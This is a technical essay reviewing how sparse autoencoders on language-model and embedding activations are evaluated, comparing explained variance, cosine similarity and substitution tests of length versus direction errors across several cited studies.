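A standard encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's row of the encoder matrix and adding an offset. The dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so doubling the activation doubles the dot product for every feature. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so it can keep a feature on a token with a long activation and drop one on a token whose shorter activation matches its feature's direction better.

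Naihin and Stambler replace the dot product with

score = e^b · ‖x‖^a · cos(x, w) + offset

where x is the activation minus the decoder offset and w is the feature's encoder row. Training chooses a and b. With a = 1 this is the ordinary dot product, apart from a constant factor, and with a = 0 the length has no effect. The decoder and the reconstruction error that training minimises stay the same.

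They trained the SAEs on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 features, of which 80 were active on average. The learned value of a was 0.26, so doubling the length of an activation multiplies the length factor by only about 1.2. When each feature had its own a, the values averaged 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

The encoder's output must depend partly on the input's length, because the decoder columns all have length 1 and the length of the reconstruction has to come from the feature strengths. In an early test with plain cosines and no scale factor, the SAE explained only 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its features went dead (stopped activating) during training.

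#### The same overall score, different scores by length

The overall explained variance was almost identical for all three SAEs. Naihin and Stambler then sorted the tokens into four equal groups by vector length and calculated a score for each group.

| Tokens | Standard | Cosine-scored, one value of a | Cosine-scored, one value per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Shortest quarter | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
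| Second quarter | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| Third quarter | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| Longest quarter | −183.5 | 0.329 | 0.252 |

On the longest quarter of inputs, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. An SAE from another research group failed similarly, with a score of −136. For the cosine-scored SAEs, the paper gives a length ratio of 0.55 in one place and about 1.0 in another, so it is unclear whether they preserve the length or lose almost half of it.

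The standard SAE's overall score is hard to reconcile with this ratio, because a 9.5-fold overshoot on every token in the longest quarter would put the pooled explained variance below −17.

Massive activations could reconcile the overshoot with the overall score of 0.77, but they don't explain the longest quarter's score of −184. At the same layer of the same model, though on different text, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 99.1% of the variance because of about 0.8% of the tokens. If the SAE reconstructed those tokens well and stretched only the others in the longest quarter, the overshoot would add only about 0.16 to pooled FVU. But the extreme tokens all fall in the longest quarter, where they would make up about 3.3% of the tokens and raise the variance to nearly four times that of the whole dataset. The quarter's own score would then be at least 0.76.

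Naihin and Stambler's explanation, given in a footnote, is that the variance within the longest quarter is comparatively small. We can check this against the scores. The quarter's mean squared error is 184.5 times its own variance. For the overall FVU to be 0.23, that error can be at most 0.92 times the overall variance, so the quarter's variance would have to be below 0.5% of the overall variance.

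This is implausible with the extreme tokens included, because the variance within the longest quarter is then far too large. It is also implausible without them, because a quarter of all activations would have to differ from one common vector by at most about 7% of their length. The direction of that vector would then account for at least about a third of the variance, since the remaining tokens would have to balance it on the other side of the mean, but Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for only 2.5% at this layer after they removed the extreme tokens.

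Averaging the scores doesn't resolve the conflict either, since the standard SAE's four quarter scores average about −45. The paper gives the pooled formula but describes the result as "computed per token and aggregated". Its appendices repeat the scores by quarter without explaining how the overall figure combines the tokens, so it's unclear how the 0.77 was calculated.

The figures would be consistent if the 0.77 came from data without the extreme tokens and the scores by quarter came from data with them, though the paper does not confirm this. The first three quarters score between 0.74 and 0.78, so we would expect an overall score near 0.77 if the ordinary tokens in the last quarter behaved similarly. The last quarter's −184 would then mainly reflect a failure on fewer than 1% of tokens, like the failures of the Qwen Scope SAEs on tokens excluded from their training.

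#### The probing gain

The clearest evidence for the new encoder comes from eight text-classification datasets and does not depend on the disputed scores. For each task, such as identifying a language or a person's profession, Naihin and Stambler found the single feature that best predicted the right answer. Average accuracy was 66.7% with the standard SAE, 80.8% with one value of a for all features, and 81.3% with a separate value for each feature. The SAEs' explained variance differed by only 0.002.

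Most of the gain came from features that the standard SAE lacked. Only 8,661 of the standard SAE's features had a close counterpart in the cosine-scored SAE, and when both SAEs could use only these shared features, the gap shrank to 2 percentage points. The standard SAE's remaining features had 86% of their activity on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms.

In another test, they kept the weights of trained SAEs and changed only the scoring rule. Switching a standard SAE from the dot product to the cosine score raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 76.3% but lowered its explained variance from 0.709 to 0.599. Switching a cosine-scored SAE to the dot product lowered its accuracy from 76.6% to 69.8% and also lowered its explained variance. The scoring rule therefore affects accuracy directly, and can raise it even when the reconstruction gets worse.

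The advantage depends on the task, model and layer. The standard SAE scored 91.5% at recognising whether a product review was positive, against 88.0% for the version with one value per feature. On Gemma-2-2B the average gain was only 3.4 percentage points, and the gain disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. When a language model was used to describe individual features and predict when they would be active, its success rate was similar for all the SAEs, at 19% to 21%.

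## Cosine similarity as the alternative for normalised embeddings

Programs that use CLIP embeddings usually discard their lengths. To find the images that match a caption, a program divides the caption's embedding and every image's embedding by their norms, then ranks the images by their dot products with the caption. Doubling an embedding's length doesn't change the ranking. If someone plans to use an SAE's reconstructions in this way, a measure that penalises them for being 20% too short counts an error that normalisation removes.

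Cosine similarity depends only on direction:

cos(x, x̂) = x·x̂ / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Multiplying either vector by a positive number does not change the cosine similarity. Papers usually report its average over a dataset. The SAE that made every centred vector a fifth too short has an explained variance of 0.96, but its cosine similarity on the same vectors is 1.

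Zaigrajew and colleagues added cosine similarity to their evaluation because SAEs have trouble with magnitude and people commonly scale CLIP embeddings to unit length. Naihin and Stambler's cosine-scored encoder is a separate use of cosine similarity, and it still trains on squared error.

### When both vectors have length 1

If every embedding and every reconstruction has length 1, cosine similarity and FVU are two versions of the same measure. The squared error of one reconstruction is

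‖x − x̂‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x̂‖² − 2x·x̂ = 2(1 − cos θ)

and the variance of the data is

E‖x − μ‖² = E‖x‖² − ‖μ‖² = 1 − ‖μ‖²

Dividing the average squared error by the variance gives

FVU = 2(1 − mean cosine) / (1 − ‖μ‖²)

The denominator of FVU depends only on the data, so on a single dataset the SAE with the higher mean cosine always has the lower FVU. Across datasets, the same mean cosine can correspond to very different FVU values, as the table shows for three lengths of the mean vector.

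| Mean cosine | Explained variance, ‖μ‖ = 0 | ‖μ‖ = 0.7 | ‖μ‖ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.61 | −1.05 |

The formula can also roughly convert explained variance to cosine similarity. For similarity search, Shin and Kim set an unwanted SAE feature to zero, decode, and search with the resulting vector. They report an explained variance of 0.9259 but no cosine. If both the sentence embeddings and the reconstructions had length 1, the average cosine would be about 0.963 if the mean embedding were zero, or 0.981 if it had length 0.7.

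An SAE's outputs do not usually have length 1, even when all its inputs do, so the formula is exact only for outputs rescaled to length 1. When only x has length 1, the squared error also depends on the length of x̂, and its minimum over that length is 1 − cos²θ. At a cosine of 0.98 this minimum is 0.0396, compared with 0.04 for a reconstruction of length 1, so the formula is still nearly right for an accurate SAE whose outputs are about the right length. The gap is larger at a cosine of 0.8, where the two values are 0.36 and 0.40.

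### A test on satellite embeddings

The formula can be used to check for length errors when a paper reports both measures on unit-length data. *AlphaEarth Foundations*, a Google model, summarises a year of satellite imagery for each 10-metre pixel as a vector of 64 numbers with length 1. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports the cosine similarity, squared error and explained variance of several methods on these vectors. Dividing the squared error by the FVU gives a variance of about 0.895. Because the vectors have length 1, the squared length of their mean is about 1 − 0.895 = 0.105, so the mean has a length of about 0.32.

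The next table compares the published FVU with the value the formula predicts from the cosine. The three trained SAEs each have 1,024 features, about 16 of which are active per pixel. The Matryoshka SAE is a BatchTopK SAE with an extra training term that makes the first fifth of its features reconstruct the input on their own. The frozen-decoder SAE has random decoder columns, and only its encoder is trained. The last row shows reconstruction from the first 16 principal components of the data.

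| Method | Mean cosine | Predicted FVU | Published FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.988 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Matryoshka | 0.987 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| L1 penalty | 0.975 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.894 | 0.237 | 0.225 |
| 16 principal components | 0.845 | 0.346 | 0.304 |

The prediction is almost exact for BatchTopK and Matryoshka but too high for the two least accurate methods. Their reconstructions probably have lengths below 1, as the best reconstructions at those angles should. Using 1 − cos²θ for the frozen decoder instead gives 0.224, very close to the published 0.225.

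Only the SAE with an L1 penalty has a clearly higher FVU than expected from its cosine similarity. Its squared error is 0.0588, of which the error in direction accounts for about 0.0494. The remaining 0.0094 corresponds to reconstructions whose lengths differ from the best length by about 10% of the input's length. Since an L1 penalty causes shrinkage, the reconstructions are probably too short, at about 88% of the input's length. The paper shows maps of individual coordinates and notes that this SAE reproduces the right structure "at a slightly lower amplitude", which is consistent with shrinkage.

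This error is too small to change any ranking. Without it, the L1 SAE would have an FVU of about 0.056, still twice that of BatchTopK. Explained variance and cosine similarity give the same order for all eight methods in the paper. They also give the same order as each other on Tessera, a second set of satellite embeddings, which have 128 coordinates and vary in length. Either measure is therefore enough for choosing among these SAEs.

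### Where the measures disagree on CLIP

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their SAEs on CLIP embeddings of images from CC3M, a large collection of captioned pictures, and evaluated them on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 categories. Their centred vectors vary in length, so the unit-length formula does not apply, and explained variance and cosine similarity can give conflicting results.

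To see whether a reconstruction preserves the content of an image, the researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the ImageNet category from the CLIP embedding. They compared its predictions on original and reconstructed embeddings. The table shows four SAEs, each with 6,144 features.

| SAE | FVU | Mean cosine | Same category predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.03 | 0.185 | 0.928 | 93.6% |
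| TopK, k = 64 | 0.172 | 0.912 | 93.0% |
| TopK, k = 512 | 0.346 | 0.923 | 95.0% |
| TopK, k = 32 | 0.245 | 0.874 | 90.3% |

These figures come from the paper's full results. A table in its main text gives 97.7% agreement for the L1 SAE, but the full results list that value for a different SAE, with λ = 0.01.

The TopK SAE with k = 64 has a better FVU than the L1 SAE but a worse cosine similarity. It also changes the probe's predictions slightly more, with agreement 0.6 percentage points lower. The KL divergence between the probe's predicted probabilities before and after reconstruction shows a larger difference, at 60.1 × 10⁻⁶ for TopK and 50.5 × 10⁻⁶ for L1 (lower is better).

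FVU and cosine similarity disagree more strongly for the TopK SAEs with k = 512 and k = 32. The k = 512 SAE has a much higher FVU, but it also has a much higher cosine similarity, and the share of images on which the probe gives the same answer is nearly 5 percentage points higher.

#### Estimating the length error

The paper doesn't report the lengths of the reconstructions, but the error due to length can be roughly estimated from its FVU and mean cosine similarity. For a single vector, the relative squared error is the sum of a direction term, 1 − cos²θ, and a term for how far the reconstruction's length is from the best length for its direction. The length term is therefore approximately FVU − (1 − c²), where c is the mean cosine similarity.

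| SAE | FVU | Direction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.03 | 0.185 | 0.139 | 0.046 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.004 |
| TopK, k = 512 | 0.346 | 0.148 | 0.198 |
| TopK, k = 32 | 0.245 | 0.236 | 0.009 |

The last two columns are approximate inferences, not results from the paper. The FVU gives more weight to long vectors, whereas the mean cosine weights every vector equally. The square of an average cosine also differs from the average of the squared cosines, although this changes the result by at most 0.004 for these four SAEs.

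By this estimate, almost all the error of the TopK SAE with k = 64 is in direction, while a quarter of the L1 SAE's error is in length. Rescaling could lower the L1 SAE's FVU to about 0.14, below the TopK SAE's 0.17.

Because the length term is squared, the remainder does not indicate whether the reconstructions are too long or too short. For the L1 SAE, a remainder of 0.046 means a typical deviation of about 0.21 from the best length ratio of 0.93, so the reconstructions could be about 71% or about 114% as long as the centred inputs. The L1 penalty makes the shorter length far more likely.

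The TopK SAE with k = 512 has no such penalty to indicate whether its reconstructions are about 48% or 137% as long as the inputs. The standard deviation of its FVU across images is 0.442, larger than the average of 0.346, so a minority of images with very large errors may account for much of the score. Reconstructions that are too long would explain such errors more easily, because lengthening a reconstruction beyond its best length can raise its relative error without limit, while shrinking it towards zero can never raise the error above 1.

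Some length errors may come from how the researchers ran the TopK SAEs. After training, they removed the limit of k features and kept every positive entry of the code. The SAE trained with k = 64 then used about 300 features per image, and training had never fitted the strengths of the extra ones. Judging by the estimates, this did little harm at k = 64. It is also unlikely to explain the length errors at k = 512, because that SAE used about 480 features on average, fewer than its limit.

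#### How often each measure matches the probe

The paper concludes that both FVU and cosine similarity correlate well with the probe results, and the full figures support this. The figures cover 16 SAEs with 6,144 features, but the probe results printed for TopK with k = 128 duplicate those for k = 256, so only the other 15 SAEs are compared here. They form 105 pairs. Cosine similarity orders two of these pairs differently from the KL divergence, and FVU orders nine differently. Six of the nine involve the L1 SAE with λ = 0.03 or the TopK SAE with k = 512, which have the largest estimated length errors.

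This is modest evidence that direction matters more than length for classifying CLIP embeddings. However, the test favours cosine similarity. Scaling an embedding multiplies the probe's score for every category by the same constant, apart from fixed offsets, so the winning category seldom changes. A task that used the length would give a different result.

The reversal between the L1 SAE and TopK with k = 64 appears again on a smaller version of CLIP with 512 coordinates, where the L1 SAE has the higher FVU (0.154 against 0.138) but the higher cosine (0.936 against 0.930). The reversal also depends on the size of the SAE. When Zaigrajew and colleagues doubled the number of features for the larger CLIP model, the L1 SAE was better by both measures, with an FVU of 0.147 against 0.174.

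A high cosine similarity also doesn't guarantee a useful sparse code. The researchers measured whether images with similar embeddings also have similar codes, on a scale where higher is better. The TopK SAE with k = 32 scored 0.711, while the one with k = 512 scored 0.006 despite its much higher cosine similarity.

### Captions, and explained variance below zero

CLIP places captions in the same space as images, so Zaigrajew and colleagues also applied the image-trained SAEs to caption embeddings. They centred and scaled these embeddings with the captions' own mean and scaling constant. Many of the SAEs reconstructed the caption embeddings poorly.

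| SAE | FVU | Explained variance | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, k = 16 | 1.222 | −0.222 | 0.416 |
| TopK, k = 32 | 1.095 | −0.095 | 0.511 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.03 | 0.427 | 0.573 | 0.802 |
| TopK, k = 512 | 0.386 | 0.614 | 0.865 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 0.742 |
| Matryoshka | 0.060 | 0.940 | 0.971 |

The Matryoshka SAE in this table is the researchers' own design. It is trained to reconstruct each input with several different numbers of active features at once, and this version gives more weight in training to the sparser reconstructions.

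A negative explained variance means that an SAE does worse than always predicting the mean. It doesn't show why, but cosine similarity can help. On captions, the TopK SAE with k = 32 has a mean cosine of 0.511, or an angle of about 59 degrees. The direction is poor but still carries some information, and a short enough vector in that direction would be closer to the input than the mean is. The reconstructions must therefore be too long for their accuracy. If every caption had the same cosine and length ratio, an FVU of 1.095 would require reconstructions about 11% longer than the inputs, while the best length at that angle is 51% of the input length.

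The estimate of length error breaks down for two of the SAEs in the table. For TopK with k = 256, the squared mean cosine is 0.551, so the estimated direction error is 0.449. This exceeds the total FVU of 0.366, so it implies a negative length error, which is impossible. The estimate fails because the cosines vary widely across captions, with a standard deviation of 0.301. The mean of the squared cosines is the squared mean plus the variance, or about 0.641. Using it instead lowers the estimated direction error to 0.359 and leaves 0.007 for length error.

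The same correction for TopK with k = 512 gives a direction error of 0.242 and a remainder of 0.144. This SAE recovers the captions' directions considerably better than the SAE with k = 256, but its errors in length make its FVU slightly worse. For anyone who will normalise the embeddings, the two SAEs differ much more than their explained variances of 0.614 and 0.634 suggest.

### A larger gap on Gemma-4

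The widest disagreement comes from Grandien and colleagues' comparison of six types of SAE. They trained each type on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings and on activations of Gemma-4 E2B, a small Google model that takes text and images as input. The Gemma activations are from the residual stream at layer 26 of 35, at image patch positions.

One of the six types, H-SAE, arranges its features in two levels. It selects 32 general features from the upper level and, for each, adds one feature from a small group of more specific ones. The table compares H-SAE with TopK and with MP-SAE, which selects features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

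| SAE on Gemma-4 | FVU | Mean cosine | Direction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.192 | 0.899 | 0.193 | −0.001 |
| MP-SAE | 0.145 | 0.924 | 0.145 | 0.000 |
| H-SAE | 0.217 | 0.945 | 0.107 | 0.110 |

H-SAE has the best cosine and the worst FVU of all six types. The results hardly varied across three training runs, so chance does not explain this. For the other five types, the remainder is within 0.004 of zero. For H-SAE it is about half the FVU, which would mean that the reconstructions' lengths are typically off from their best value by about a third of the input's length. If multiplying every reconstruction by the same factor could correct this, H-SAE's FVU would fall to about 0.11, the lowest of the six.

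This estimate needs more caution than the ones for CLIP images because Grandien and colleagues use the within-vector FVU, which ignores any error that adds the same amount to every coordinate. Ignoring that error is unlikely to have created the gap, since it lowers the FVU, whereas H-SAE's FVU is higher than its cosine would suggest. This assumes that H-SAE and TopK received the same inputs.

The cause of the length error is less clear. H-SAE has an L1 penalty, which could make its reconstructions too short. But the researchers list the same penalty value for all three models, and the remainder is close to zero on CLIP and DINOv2. On those two models, TopK is better than H-SAE by both measures. H-SAE also has no encoder or decoder offset, so it cannot correct a constant error in its output, though this should matter little if the inputs have zero mean. The norm ratio on Gemma-4 would show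 directly whether the reconstructions are too short.

### What cosine similarity leaves out

Cosine similarity ignores every error in length. An SAE could make one reconstruction half as long as its input and the next ten times as long, and still score 1. This is harmless if every vector is normalised separately before use, but it causes problems if the vectors are combined first. For example, a category is often represented by the average of several image embeddings, and in an average of reconstructions the longest ones would have the most influence.

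Values close to 1 can also make an SAE look more accurate than it is. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, 0.95 to 18 degrees and 0.9 to 26 degrees. An 8-degree rotation could change an embedding's cosine with a search query from 0.5 to as low as about 0.37 or as high as about 0.62, though random errors in hundreds of dimensions would usually change it much less.

#### The score of a constant output

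Cosine similarity has no built-in comparison with a trivial competitor. If the embeddings have length 1 and an SAE always outputs their mean μ, its average score is

E[x·μ] / ‖μ‖ = ‖μ‖² / ‖μ‖ = ‖μ‖

If the mean of the normalised embeddings has length 0.7, an SAE that outputs this mean whatever its input has an average cosine similarity of 0.7 and an explained variance of 0. An average cosine similarity of 0.85 on the same data is only halfway between this constant output and perfect reconstruction.

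The size of this problem varies between models. Grandien and colleagues report that the average cosine similarity between two DINOv2 image embeddings is about 0.01. For unit-length vectors, this average is the squared length of the mean embedding, so a constant output in the direction of the mean would score about 0.1. On the AlphaEarth embeddings, it would score about 0.32.

Copernicus-FM is at the other extreme. Each of its published embeddings averages all the satellite observations of an area about 28 kilometres across, which makes the embeddings resemble one another. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that always outputting the mean embedding gives a cosine of 0.98. The paper's BatchTopK SAE with 16 active features explains 87% of the variance of these embeddings, while a version with a frozen random decoder explains 12%. If the embeddings differ from their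 mean mainly in directions perpendicular to it, the cosines on the original vectors would be roughly 0.997 for the trained SAE and 0.983 for the random one. Both look excellent, although the random one has learned almost nothing about the differences between places. The paper avoids this problem by subtracting the mean before training.

#### A few large coordinates

A cosine can also depend almost entirely on a few coordinates. For example, suppose a vector has 768 coordinates, one equal to 100 and the rest 1 or −1. A reconstruction that gets the large coordinate right and sets the other 767 to zero has a cosine of 0.96 with the original.

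Massive activations create vectors like this on a few tokens. They distort an average cosine less than pooled FVU, because the average gives every token the same weight. If 0.8% of the tokens have extreme lengths, raising their cosines from 0 to 1 raises the average by only 0.008. A coordinate that is large on most tokens is a bigger problem for cosine similarity. Subtracting the mean removes this coordinate if its value is nearly constant, but makes no difference if the value switches between 100 and −100.

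#### What centring changes

Subtracting the mean from both vectors before calculating the cosine reduces the score of a constant output, usually to about zero. But centring can raise the score when a few tokens are extremely long. In the earlier example with one very long token in a hundred, centring adds the same offset to all the ordinary tokens, and this offset has the same length as their content. An SAE that outputs only this offset has an average cosine of about 0.69 with centring and about zero without it.

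Centring also changes which angle the cosine measures. Programs normalise the whole CLIP embedding, including the mean. An error that changes only the length of the centred vector can still change the direction of the whole embedding. For example, suppose every embedding has length 1, the mean has length 0.7, and each embedding's difference from the mean is perpendicular to the mean. If the reconstruction makes every difference 20% too short, the centred cosine stays at 1, but the whole embedding turns by about 6 degrees.

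Zaigrajew and colleagues appear to report centred cosines. For most of their SAEs on images, 1 minus the squared cosine is within 0.01 of the FVU, which would be unlikely if only one of the two measures included the mean. The L1 SAE's advantage over TopK with k = 64 may therefore not hold for complete CLIP embeddings. The table shows estimated cosines after adding back means of different lengths, assuming that the L1 SAE's centred reconstructions are 71% as long as their inputs and TopK's are 85% as long. Each percentage is the shorter of two possible lengths.

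| Length of the mean | L1 penalty, λ = 0.03 | TopK, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.928 | 0.912 |
| 0.5 | 0.939 | 0.934 |
| 0.7 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| 0.9 | 0.983 | 0.984 |

The L1 SAE's lead shrinks as the mean gets longer, and TopK is slightly ahead when the mean has a length of 0.9. When the mean makes up most of the vector, any error in the length or direction of the centred part changes the direction of the whole vector. FVU counts both kinds of error, so on embeddings with a long mean it can predict the error in the final direction better than the centred cosine. Someone who plans to normalise the embeddings can measure that error directly by adding the mean back to each reconstruction before calculating the cosine, and can report the score of the mean alone for comparison.

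## Whether the model uses the length that is lost

When an activation in the middle of a network is reconstructed, the remaining layers should compute the same thing from the reconstruction as from the original. Angles and lengths are only indirect evidence of whether they do. Researchers test this directly by substitution. They run the model on a text, replace the activation x at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, let the later layers run as usual, and measure how much the next-token predictions change.

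### Measuring the change in predictions

The simpler measure is the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, averaged over the text. If the substitution lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss on that token rises by log 2, or about 0.69. The KL divergence compares the predictions for every possible next token t:

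KL = Σₜ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p is the original prediction and q is the prediction after the substitution. The sum is 0 only if the two are identical.

The loss can stay the same while the predictions change. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 20% with both the original and the reconstructed activations, but spreads the other 80% over different tokens, the loss is unchanged and the KL divergence is large. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers KL divergence for this reason. A reader of the post replied that changes among the wrong tokens may be noise that nobody needs to explain.

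Loss and KL divergence can rank SAEs in opposite orders. For each token, *ScopeSAE* replaces the activation at the layer that most affects the prediction. On a small Llama model, its reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20 compared with the unmodified model, while those of a TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. Yet its KL divergence was 495, against 109 for TopK, and its squared error was also higher. Its reconstructions made the predictions more accurate but moved them further from the original model's than TopK's did. KL divergence is therefore the better measure here of whether an SAE preserves what the model does.

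Neither measure separates length from direction, because x̂ differs from x in both. Testing length alone requires replacing x with a vector that has the same direction but a different length.

### Normalisation and the residual stream

The argument for ignoring length is that LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same output for a vector and for any positive multiple of it. If an SAE shortens an activation without changing its direction, the next sublayer receives the same input and computes the same output.

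The reply is that the sublayer adds this output to the residual stream, which nobody has normalised. Write f for the output. The original stream becomes x + f, but a stream shortened to 80% becomes

0.8x + f = 0.8 (x + 1.25f)

The next normalisation removes the factor of 0.8, leaving the original vector plus an addition that is 1.25 times too large. The same applies to every later addition, because each one joins a stream whose older part is too short. From the second sublayer onwards, the inputs also point in slightly different directions, so the additions themselves begin to change.

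The effect of a length error depends on the size of what later sublayers add. If x is (10, 0) and the next sublayer adds (0, 1), the sum lies 5.7 degrees from x. If x is shortened to (8, 0), the angle is 7.1 degrees. With an addition of (0, 5), the angles are 26.6 and 32 degrees. The effect also depends on the layer. Most of these models normalise once more just before predicting, so a length error after the last addition has no effect, while one near the start affects nearly everything the model adds.

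The argument from normalisation also doesn't cover reconstructions that shorten only the difference from the dataset mean, because this usually turns the raw vector.

### SAEs that nobody asked to preserve length

An SAE trained only to preserve the model's predictions can lose any length that doesn't affect them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained such SAEs on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. Their end-to-end SAE minimises the KL divergence after substitution plus an L1 penalty, with no term for reconstruction error. A variant adds the squared error at all later layers. They compared both with an ordinary SAE that minimises squared error at its own layer.

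The table gives the average norm ratio for SAEs placed before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from 0. The first token has its own columns because its activation is exceptionally long, with a norm of around 3,000 at layer 6.

| SAE | First token: layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Other tokens: layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
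| End-to-end | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Braun and colleagues chose SAEs that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts. At layer 10, the ordinary SAE raised the loss by 0.122 and the end-to-end SAE by 0.131, although the end-to-end SAE's outputs had only 15% of the original length on ordinary tokens. They explain the short outputs by pointing to LayerNorm, which rescales them before the next sublayer, but add that the shortening still disrupts the balance between these outputs and those of later layers. The L1 penalty probably pushes the outputs to shrink.

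The pattern across layers fits the way each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The end-to-end SAE at layer 2 keeps 67% of the length, so additions from the ten layers after it count about 1.5 times as much as they would at full length. At layer 10, later additions count almost seven times as much, but only two layers follow.

These ratios do not mean that one could shorten GPT-2's own activations to 15% of their length without harm. The end-to-end SAEs also reproduce direction much worse than the ordinary ones, and training may have produced directions that compensate for the oversized additions. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the explained variance of the end-to-end SAEs improved greatly, but they still reconstructed worse than the ordinary SAE.

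At layer 10 of GPT-2, the first principal component (PC1) is almost exactly the direction of the first token's huge activation. For every token except the first, the researchers replaced the value along PC1 with one from a different text. The KL divergence was 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading components. Delisle and Tan, however, found severe damage when they flattened PC1 on all tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B. If the two models work alike, their predictions depend on the extreme tokens having a large value along PC1, but hardly at all on the exact value for other tokens.

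### Changing the length alone

Gurnee tested SAEs on GPT-2 small with two million tokens of text. He replaced each activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and, separately, with a random point as far from x as x̂ was. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

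Shrinkage was an obvious possible cause, so he added two controls. One kept the original activation's direction but gave it the reconstruction's length, and its KL divergence was almost zero. The other kept the reconstruction's direction but restored the original length. It did slightly more damage than the uncorrected reconstruction, which is consistent with its larger squared error. The damage in GPT-2's residual stream therefore came from errors in direction.

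A reader who had proposed fine-tuning SAEs to fix shrinkage pointed out that correcting the length of the whole vector is close to that method but not the same. Shrinkage also changes the vector's direction, and the length control leaves that out. The control also makes a much smaller change than the SAE does. If a reconstruction has a cosine of 0.9 with the original and 90% of its length, the relative squared error is 0.19, but shortening the original to 90% gives an error of only 0.01. The near-zero result may be partly due to the small size of this change.

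Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later changed the interpretation of the gap in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They argued that random points are too easy a comparison, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others and a random error falls mostly in directions to which the model is insensitive. They instead drew random vectors with the same covariance as real activations and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. Compared with these errors, the SAE's no longer looked unusually harmful. The two did about the same damage at layer 6, though other layers varied considerably. This result doesn't affect the length control, which used no random directions.

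Lee and Heimersheim also lengthened the error vectors of end-to-end SAEs at layer 6. The KL divergence stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose steeply. The average distance between two activations at that layer is about 82. An error that consists largely of shortening would produce this pattern, because lengthening it hardly changes the activation's direction until little of the original vector is left, and then changes it quickly.

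### Errors of equal size

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compares changes in length and direction that move each activation by the same distance δ. To change the length, Vardhan and Teja lengthened or shortened the activation by δ, at random. To change the direction, they rotated it in a random direction by the angle that moves its tip by δ. They applied each change to every token at every layer from 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, where activations typically have a length of 15 to 25. The unmodified model had a loss of 4.107.

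| Distance δ | Share of the length | Rise in loss, length changed | Rise in loss, direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–7% | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 8–13% | 0.042 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 20–33% | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 10 | 40–67% | 3.262 | 7.061 |

Direction matters far more than length at every distance here, by a factor of about 43 at the smallest. But the damage from length errors grows quickly as they get larger. Errors of around 10%, which are common in SAEs, add only 0.042 even when repeated at eight layers, while errors of 20% to 33% add 0.7. A single SAE acts at one layer, so it should do less damage than these figures suggest. However, its length errors mostly have the same sign, so they would not cancel as random ones can.

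The experiment also shows that the effect of changing the lengths grew in later layers. At δ = 5, the length-changed activations were 12.7 away from the originals at layer 15, where the interventions ended, and 38.9 away at the final layer. If the later layers had added the same vectors to both, the distance would have stayed at 12.7. Changing only the lengths therefore altered what those layers computed.

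The result reversed on grammar. Vardhan and Teja used 200 pairs of sentences to test whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability, such as "The dogs run" over "The dogs runs". At δ = 5, changing lengths lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while changing directions lowered it only to 87.9%. The small drop from changing directions is odd, because the same rotations nearly doubled the loss. A possible reason is that the two sentences in a pair are almost identical, so damage that lowers the probability of both need not change which is more probable. The drop of 20 percentage points from changing lengths still strongly suggests that length matters. The researchers found different patterns in models with RMSNorm, so neither result necessarily applies to those models.

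### Swapping directions and lengths between tokens

Naihin and Stambler report evidence from several comparisons in Qwen3-8B, a model that uses RMSNorm. The ratios differ by three orders of magnitude because the experiments differ.

| Comparison | Layer | KL from direction ÷ KL from length |
|---|---|---|
| Swap between random tokens, as quoted in the main text | One layer | 219 |
| Swap between random tokens, 500 pairs per layer | Three layers | 87 to 2,560 |
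| Patching either direction or length | 18 | About 10 |
| Random new direction, or length multiplied by 0.5 to 5 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Same | 18 | 3.5 |
| Same | 27 | 11.6 |
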